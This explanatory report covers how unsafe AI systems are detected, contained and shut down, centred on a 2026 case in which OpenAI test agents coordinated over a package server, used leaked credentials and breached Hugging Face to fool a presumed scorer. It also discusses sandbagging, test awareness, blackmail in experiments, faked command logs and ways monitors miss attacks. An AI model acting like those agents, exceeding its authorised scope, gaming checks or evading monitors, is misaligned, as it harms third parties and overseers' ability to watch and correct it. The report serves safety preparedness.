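# Detecting, containing and shutting down unsafe AI systems, and why preparedness lags behind biological and cyber risks

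## What it means to detect, contain and shut down an AI system

Responding to an unsafe AI system involves noticing that it is behaving dangerously (detection), limiting what it can reach or change (containment), and stopping it from running (shutdown). These measures are for cases where prevention, which means training a model to behave well, has failed or may fail. Prevention has received most of the attention so far. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on managing a system that is already operating outside human control. Interest rose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can run code, browse the web and act over many steps without a person approving each one.

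### Where an AI system physically is

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips receive a user's request over the internet, calculate a reply and send it back. The user's phone only displays the reply. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy site about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that switching the phone off therefore doesn't affect the model.

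One set of chips can serve only so many people at once, so a company with millions of users runs many copies of the same weights, often in buildings it does not own. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes users reaching the company's Claude models through Anthropic's own programming interface, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. The copies ran on three families of chip. Another Anthropic announcement adds Microsoft's cloud to these routes. Large customers may also have copies set aside for them. The workplace messaging company Slack has described running an outside provider's model in a sealed area of Amazon's cloud, spread over several of Amazon's regions, where Slack could not read the weights and the provider could not read Slack's data.

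Training a leading model takes far more computing power than using it to answer requests. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

In an AI agent, the model is only one part of the system. Another program, which may run on a customer's server far from the model, passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. The agent also holds credentials for other systems, such as passwords and access keys. If the operator cuts off the model, the agent can't make further decisions, but scripts it has already started elsewhere keep running and accounts it has created stay open. This is why one security executive quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advises companies to give each agent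 its own identity, so that they can revoke its access.

"Kill switch" is the popular name for any prepared means of shutdown. The name suggests a single lever, which a factory can have. For AI, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. Unplugging a system is easy when the operator knows which machines are running it and can reach all of them. No single cable shuts down a system with copies in several companies' data centres, each of which has backup systems, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes.

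### How the three tasks depend on one another

Detection means noticing dangerous behaviour early enough to act on it. Discovering a year later what an AI agent did is useful for an inquiry, but it is too late to count as detection. An operator may have people read logs or use a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises alerts.

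Containment includes limits that operators set before anything goes wrong, such as a sandbox (a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems), and limits they impose afterwards, such as revoking an agent's credentials during an incident. Gruetzemacher uses the word only for halting an incident in progress, and he allows that a contained system may still exist as long as it cannot operate freely. He treats removing the threat as a separate step, to be finished before anyone relaxes the limits, because dormant copies could otherwise restart the incident.

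Shutdowns vary in scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A broader shutdown would halt every copy of a model in one data centre, or every copy anywhere.

Unlike prevention, which changes what a model tends to do, containment limits what it could do if its tendencies turned out to be bad. US government agencies now recommend assuming the tendencies will be bad when planning. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell operators to build controls on the assumption that agents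 will frequently find and exploit gaps.

Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and his colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Step | Who acts | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the business using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
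| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the site's operator | Many private parties must act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Cutting power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers outside US jurisdiction |

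The obstacles at steps 2 and 3 tend to grow with time. An agent that staff notice within minutes may hold only the credentials they gave it, but after some weeks it may have created others or copied itself. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) makes the same point about the events of summer 2026. Developers moved quickly to lock their systems down, but detection had not kept pace, and they could not contain what they had not detected. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of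 control’*.

Responders need time to notice the problem, agree that it is real, and carry out the shutdown order. If an agent can set itself up on new machines in less than that total time, shutting down the old machines is unlikely to work. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot do this. They add that the failures on the ladder may not be independent. A capable system could cause several at once, for instance by feeding its operators false monitoring data so that nobody sees any reason to act.

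Containment does not depend entirely on detection. A sandbox with no route to the internet contains an agent even if nobody is watching it, provided the builders left no gap. Gruetzemacher argues that response should still work when detection works badly, because some incidents may move faster than people can decide. That is a good argument for automatic limits, but a weaker one for the higher steps of the ladder, where somebody has to know which building to contact.

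### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" is the usual name for the emergency these tools are meant for, but people use it for very different things. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that a Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, including reports of systems lying and ignoring instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment, uses the term much more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date".

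RAND's definition, from Somani and colleagues, falls between these uses. It covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopted this definition for their study.

The most detailed attempt to sort the cases comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The team placed those 12 on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which includes both preventing further harmful actions by the AI system and halting the process that it has already set off (stopping the dominoes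 mid-fall, in their image, without having to stand the fallen ones up again). From this they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is both maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

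A dollar threshold separates the first two degrees, deviation and bounded loss of control. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led a risk assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it caused losses of $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The smallest of their 12 scenarios involved losses of $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold. They classed eight scenarios as bounded and four, all extinctions, as strict. Because the literature contained no concrete scenario below the threshold, they concluded that a deviation is not really loss of control, although some deviations may be early warnings of it.

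Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because precise figures for persistence were too hard to compute. Every scenario therefore scores equally on both scales, and the graph cannot represent an event that does enormous damage in an hour and then stops, or a system that does little damage but that nobody can get rid of. This weakness matters for planning a response because those two cases call for opposite preparations. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, and say that none of their boundaries is exact.

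RAND's definition depends on whether oversight has failed, and it requires only that a catastrophe be possible. An agent that breaks out of a test and into a hospital network could meet it on the first day. Under Apollo's degrees, the same event would remain a deviation until actual or forecast damage passed $1.4 billion. RAND's definition is better for deciding when to start worrying, and Apollo's degrees are better for deciding which dangers deserve the most preparation. But RAND's definition includes no threshold, and Somani and colleagues themselves report that no clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

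Neither makes clear what "control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes the literature in general for this, and adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if an AI system causes enough disruption.

### Three boundary cases

Suppose first that a criminal asks a model to help break into a company. Oversight of the criminal has failed, but the model is doing what its user tells it to do. Colgan and colleagues exclude this kind of misuse, along with ordinary system failure, because both have owners whom the authorities can order to act. The US agencies similarly use the term "control incident" only for actions that nobody instructed, and they count an agent hijacked by an attacker's planted text as instructed. Misuse calls for a narrow response. The operator closes the account, revokes its keys and leaves the model running for everyone else, while the police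 look for the person. If the criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, the developer cannot cut off access this way because there is no account to close.

A case can also change in nature as it unfolds. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials, extracts payments and sends the firm falsified logs. By then the firm no longer directs the agent, which has become a rogue AI, a system that keeps operating against the wishes of those responsible for it.

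The second case is an agent that deletes files by mistake. Stix and colleagues describe a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. They class it as a deviation. It could count as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to cover incidents of such low severity. The American agencies' term arguably fits too, since the agent took a significant step against orders. Whichever label applies, the response is to end the session, withdraw the agent's permission to delete, and restore the files from a backup. No search is needed, because nothing has spread.

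Honest mistakes are not always minor. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could cause loss of control even in systems with exactly the goals their makers intended, since it is hard to guarantee in advance that none will occur. The same error in software that runs a power grid might pass the $1.4 billion threshold before anyone found the right session to end. Stix and colleagues propose limiting where a system is deployed, what it can reach and what it may do there. Operators can set these limits before researchers agree on which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

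The third case, a stolen copy of a model that someone else is running, is harder to classify. The developer has completely lost control of that copy, but the thief controls it. It therefore does not count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control. The European code is less clear. Its list of possible sources of the risk, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals modified, but not theft by a person. The most natural reading is that this case is a security breach followed by misuse.

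For responders, however, the stolen copy is more like a rogue AI than like the criminal's account. The developer can shut down every copy it runs, but that doesn't affect the stolen one. It also can't revoke the thief's access, and its monitoring doesn't cover the copy's traffic. Responders are left with the lower rows of the ladder, beginning with the operator of whatever data centre the copy is in, and they have to find the machines first. If the model had copied its own weights out, they would face the same search but have no thief to arrest or bargain with.

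## What the incidents of 2026 showed

Two detailed accounts, both dated 26 August, describe how AI agents left a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages that the agents sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

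Their investigation was independent, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded how the company had detected and handled the attack. Most of the dates below for when OpenAI learned something therefore rely on OpenAI's own account. The three researchers also had only six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught some of its errors and expect that they missed others.

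### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, agents could use only the named weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

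Many of the tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Agents with an impossible task and a large budget, in some cases enough to run for days, began looking for ways to cheat. They had no direct internet connection, but they could all install software packages from a shared server inside OpenAI's network. They used that server to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

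### Warnings from May to July

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team observed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

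On the same day, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training task found Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed online, and used them to set up a relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but it shows that the company's agents were already using strangers' credentials more than six weeks earlier.

On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until they sent so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. Investigators found the administrator-level compromise only after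 that. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuild. OpenAI had closed specific holes in the server, but it had trained one of the models under test, an internal research model, during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open. Agents running on that model found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on, because doing so sometimes earned a reward.

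### The attack

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched from 7 July found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also offers to the public. The agents divided up work, shared code and developed rules for who could veto an action. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

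Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and in their reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of what the agents did next, including breaking into Hugging Face, was a search for ways to fool one.

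On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July it uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose their own credentials, and by that afternoon agents were running commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

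They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

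At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that an outside process killed them. OpenAI is unlikely to have stopped them in response to the attack, because it did not yet know about it. The remaining agents were still copying source code early on 13 July, and Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

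### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack on 16 July to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

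OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach while investigating an alert about a different intrusion. On 19 July, agents in later test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them using key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might well have traced the attack without the second intrusion. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

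The table separates four episodes at OpenAI, because different people noticed them and different things ended them.

| Episode | Date | When OpenAI knew | Public disclosure | Who detected it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from training and use strangers' Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Around the same time, but only in part | By August | An internal OpenAI team | Unknown |
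| Agents take over the package server | 26 June to 5 July | Alert after 1 day; full compromise found after 9 days | By August | OpenAI's monitoring tools | OpenAI took the server offline |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, 9 days after it began | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Many agents stopped on 12 July, cause unknown; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
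| Agents break into OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | Same day | By August | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the test runs |

The most obvious failure was that OpenAI took nine days to link the breach to its agents, but the June episode may be more worrying. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it correctly identified both the test and the message board but let the run continue. Better detection tools would not have helped with that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

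Agents can do a lot before people respond to an alert, even when the response comes the same day. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

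### Incidents elsewhere

Agents from other developers have behaved similarly. Anthropic has reported cases in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to a METR post summarised by The Decoder, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards. Other incidents involved the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Irregular, a security-testing company. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said these were separate from the Hugging Face case.

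So the problem isn't confined to one company's model or one badly designed test. It is still hard to judge how common it is. METR is asking companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers examine the worst. Until they do, the number of reported cases will depend partly on how closely each company looks and how much it chooses to publish.

### Was it a loss of control?

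The case against calling the breach a loss of control is that the agents were doing the job OpenAI had given them. OpenAI told them to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them and set them impossible tasks. It had also rewarded some of the same tricks in training. Fortune (2026) took roughly this view in July, writing that the AI was "just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the breach resembles an industrial accident in which the operator gave a powerful machine a bad specification and a weak enclosure, and the remedy is to fix both.

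The transcripts published in August make that reading less plausible. The instructions restricted agents to one weakness in one target, and agents repeatedly wrote that they were going beyond this. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so. OpenAI now describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

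Some agents also gave up on their own tasks to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, such as crashing their own target program, so that the rest could learn how the test system worked. An agent that only wanted to complete its assigned task, by fair means or foul, would have had little reason to do this. (Many of the volunteers had concluded that their own chances were already ruined, which made the sacrifice cheaper.)

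Hugging Face's chief executive accepts that OpenAI meant no harm, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI is responsible for the breach either. Schneier, a security technologist, compares the breach with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. His comparison is about the operator's responsibility, which can arise from failing to control a system.

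The classification of the breach depends on which definition from the previous section is used. Human oversight clearly failed to constrain autonomous, general-purpose AI, as RAND's definition requires. It is debatable whether the consequences could have been catastrophic, which RAND also requires, though the agents did show that they could alter the infrastructure of a company that many AI developers rely on. The breach falls well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. On Apollo Research's scale it would be a deviation, because the reported harm is nowhere near $1.4 billion. It also fits the US agencies' term "control incident", since no person instructed the attack. However, about a quarter of the 100 agents in the motive analysis had joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work. The agencies' exception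 for hijacked agents doesn't clearly cover this, because the assignments came from other agents rather than an attacker.

It is probably most accurate to say that OpenAI lost oversight of its agents but kept the ability to stop them. "Loss of control", as RAND uses the term, is a fair name for the lost oversight, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that OpenAI could no longer shut the agents down.

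### What happened when people intervened

Nothing in either account suggests that an agent resisted being stopped. This lends some support to the view of Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, that the system did what it was directed to do. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access. One wrote that it would wait for the service to recover, and another posted on the message board that this line of work was dead. The transcripts contain a great deal of planning to deceive the automated scorer, and about 7% of them include faked records of commands, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

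The agents gained access that would have been useful for resisting shutdown. On 19 July they obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and they had administrator rights on systems that responders needed. OpenAI does not report that they used either to stay running.

Stopping a run did not remove the behaviour learned in the model's weights or the tools that earlier runs had left behind. The behaviour continued after the clean-up of 5 and 6 July and did not depend on any old agent surviving, because OpenAI launched new agents from a model that had already learned the same habits. Keys left by the July attackers then helped agents from a different model regain administrator access on 19 July.

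OpenAI also took time to find everything that was running, even though it owned the systems. It began stopping the test on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it identified and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

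All of this happened on machines that OpenAI could reach. Neither account describes an agent that copied its model's weights to an outside computer or kept running after an order to stop, so the breach doesn't show whether anyone could shut down a system that did either.

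## Detecting dangerous behaviour

Evidence that an AI system is behaving dangerously can come from tests before release, monitors that read the system's actions or written reasoning, the calculations inside the model, or traces that outsiders can see. Any of these can miss dangerous behaviour or raise so many false alarms that staff cannot check them all. Most of the error rates below come from Anthropic, which has published detailed accounts of its own monitoring and measured most of the rates itself.

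### Tests before release

Developers test a model by putting it into simulated situations and recording what it does. Simulations can give the model opportunities that would be too dangerous in reality. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, describe high-stakes simulations in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In experiments a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown.

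The developer has all of this evidence and decides how much of it outsiders see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had released that February, and answered more than two dozen questions.

Tests can miss behaviour that appears only rarely or in unusual conditions. Anthropic has checked its own testing process four times by training models to misbehave and seeing whether the process exposed them. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the process had missed the latest of these models, which put flaws into code only under conditions that the tests never produced. Anthropic's monitoring of actual use did detect the behaviour, which is a good reason to use both testing and monitoring.

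Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. METR thought this might have weakened Anthropic's evidence, and was "uncertain" about the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that isn't available before release.

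Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model may do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Monitors that read actions

One kind of monitor reads the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the tools it uses. Because it checks what the agent actually does, it does not depend on testers guessing in advance which situations will lead to dangerous behaviour. Only someone who holds the records of this activity can run it, usually the developer or the business that operates the agent.

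In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic described how it monitored its staff's coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, a second Claude model checked at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands, and it raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Employees could also approve or refuse many commands themselves, but Anthropic judged this check weak. Almost nothing that staff review is malicious, so they tend not to be very careful, and most let agents run simple commands without asking.

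By April, newer monitors covered most of the work done by Anthropic's most common internal agents. The table shows how much of each kind of material the company's monitors flagged.

| Material | Date (2026) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 187 invented transcripts of subtle attacks | February | 91% |
| 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute | February | 100% |
| 46 attacks supplied by other outside researchers | February | 98% |
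| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | April | 100% |
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | April | 5 of 7 |
| Invented samples of written reasoning | April | 72% |
| The best attack strategy found by a METR tester | April | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal work (lower is better) | April | 1 to 1.2% |

The monitors did well on most of the invented material. They did worst against a METR staff member who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found one strategy that worked almost every time. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses and doubts that its model would exploit the others unless someone described them to it. But it accepts that its monitoring relies significantly on secrecy. Secrecy would help less if someone who knew the system had deliberately planted bad behaviour in a model.

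A monitor also has to cover the activity in which dangerous behaviour occurs. In April, Anthropic's monitors for staff use did not cover most evaluations, or the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error (separate tools monitored that training). Anthropic later had AI agents search about 141,000 stored transcripts for cases in which its models, like OpenAI's, had entered real systems during evaluations, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

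When Anthropic wrote in February that it had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal, it did not know about the January case. That case might not have met the description, but nobody had been able to judge. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal agent work.

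Safeguards can also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. Those filters screen for human misuse, but a monitor for misbehaving AI could lapse in the same way.

### The trial of 40 simulated attacks

A single score for each kind of material doesn't show whether checking again would catch what the first check missed. Axios reports a relevant test by Anthropic, which designed 40 simulated attacks and ran ten monitoring trials. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20, so it must have caught the other 12 in some trials and missed them in others.

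Axios links the trial to Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. The monitoring appendix in the February version describes only an early pilot, whose February results are in the table above. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version after 3 March, so the trial may be described in the revised version.

Axios also reports that the monitoring "caught 50% of malicious behavior". This cannot mean half of all 400 runs:

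- If the monitoring caught each of the 12 intermediate attacks only once, it succeeded in 80 + 12 = 92 runs, or 23%.
- If it caught each of them nine times, it succeeded in 80 + 108 = 188 runs, or 47%.

The 50% probably refers to the 20 attacks out of 40 that the monitoring caught at least once.

If each run had instead had an independent 50% chance of detecting an attack, the attack would have escaped all ten runs with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 40 attacks, the expected number escaping every run would be about 0.04, but the actual number was 20. Even at an average detection rate of 23%, the lowest that the figures allow, only about three would escape every run.

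The outcome therefore depended mostly on the attack and very little on luck, so running the same monitor again mostly gives the same result. To catch the other 20 attacks, Anthropic would need a different source of evidence, such as a monitor with different strengths or a human reader.

This weakens Anthropic's argument that a model inclined to sabotage would probably try it more than once, giving the company's monitors several chances to catch it. The first half of the argument is sound, because if a model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the chance that it acts exactly once is never much more than 37%, whatever its rate of attack. But repeated attempts help only if they differ in ways that affect whether the monitor detects them. A model that kept repeating one of the 20 missed attacks would probably go undetected each time.

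Another of Anthropic's figures has led to opposite conclusions for a similar reason. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed a suspicious side task without alerting the monitor 18% of the time. VentureBeat presents this as an agent evading its maker's monitor, and notes that Anthropic uses the same figure to argue that it would almost certainly catch a model with real hidden goals. Anthropic's argument is much easier to defend if a model's attempts are roughly independent. METR adds that the test had methodological problems and that the true figure is probably lower.

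### Rare events and false alarms

Dangerous sessions are likely to be a tiny fraction of all sessions, so even a very low error rate on harmless sessions can produce nearly all of the alarms. In a hypothetical example, an operator handles a million sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches half of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which produces five correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

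- Real cases caught: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 5 in 1,005, or about 0.5%
- Staff time at 30 minutes per alarm: about 500 hours a day

Finding five cases would take more than 60 people working full eight-hour days, and the monitor would miss five others. If it caught all ten, the workload would hardly change. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the work to about 50 hours, but raising the threshold for an alarm usually makes a monitor miss more real cases.

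Anthropic has a similar workload in practice. Reviewing its 10,000 weekly flags at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a full week's work for 125 people, so the company uses AI filters to reduce the number that researchers see. In April, a filter discarded 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. When staff planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, four got through the filter to a researcher. The monitor had also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Neither reached a researcher, although Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them.

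The same trade-off affects claims made with hindsight. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the same system would have raised that week.

### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may detect a plan before the agent carries it out. It may also distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, which is difficult from actions alone. Wijk and colleagues relied on such reasoning to work out what the agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to do. The developer can read the full reasoning, while users may see only an automatic summary.

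A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of its thinking. Anthropic cites studies in which models left out important and unflattering information, and it concludes that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect an attempt at harm. But it argues that a model would struggle to hide a long series of steps, because it generally has to write down one step before it can build another on it. Anything it doesn't write down, it has to work out within the single pass of calculation that produces each small piece of text.

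Two results support this claim. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person two to three minutes, which suggests a fairly low limit on what it could work out silently. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model did no worse on maths problems, so in that domain at least, it was not storing hidden information in its choice of words. But Anthropic notes that some harmful behaviour, such as deliberately doing a task slightly badly, may not need long reasoning.

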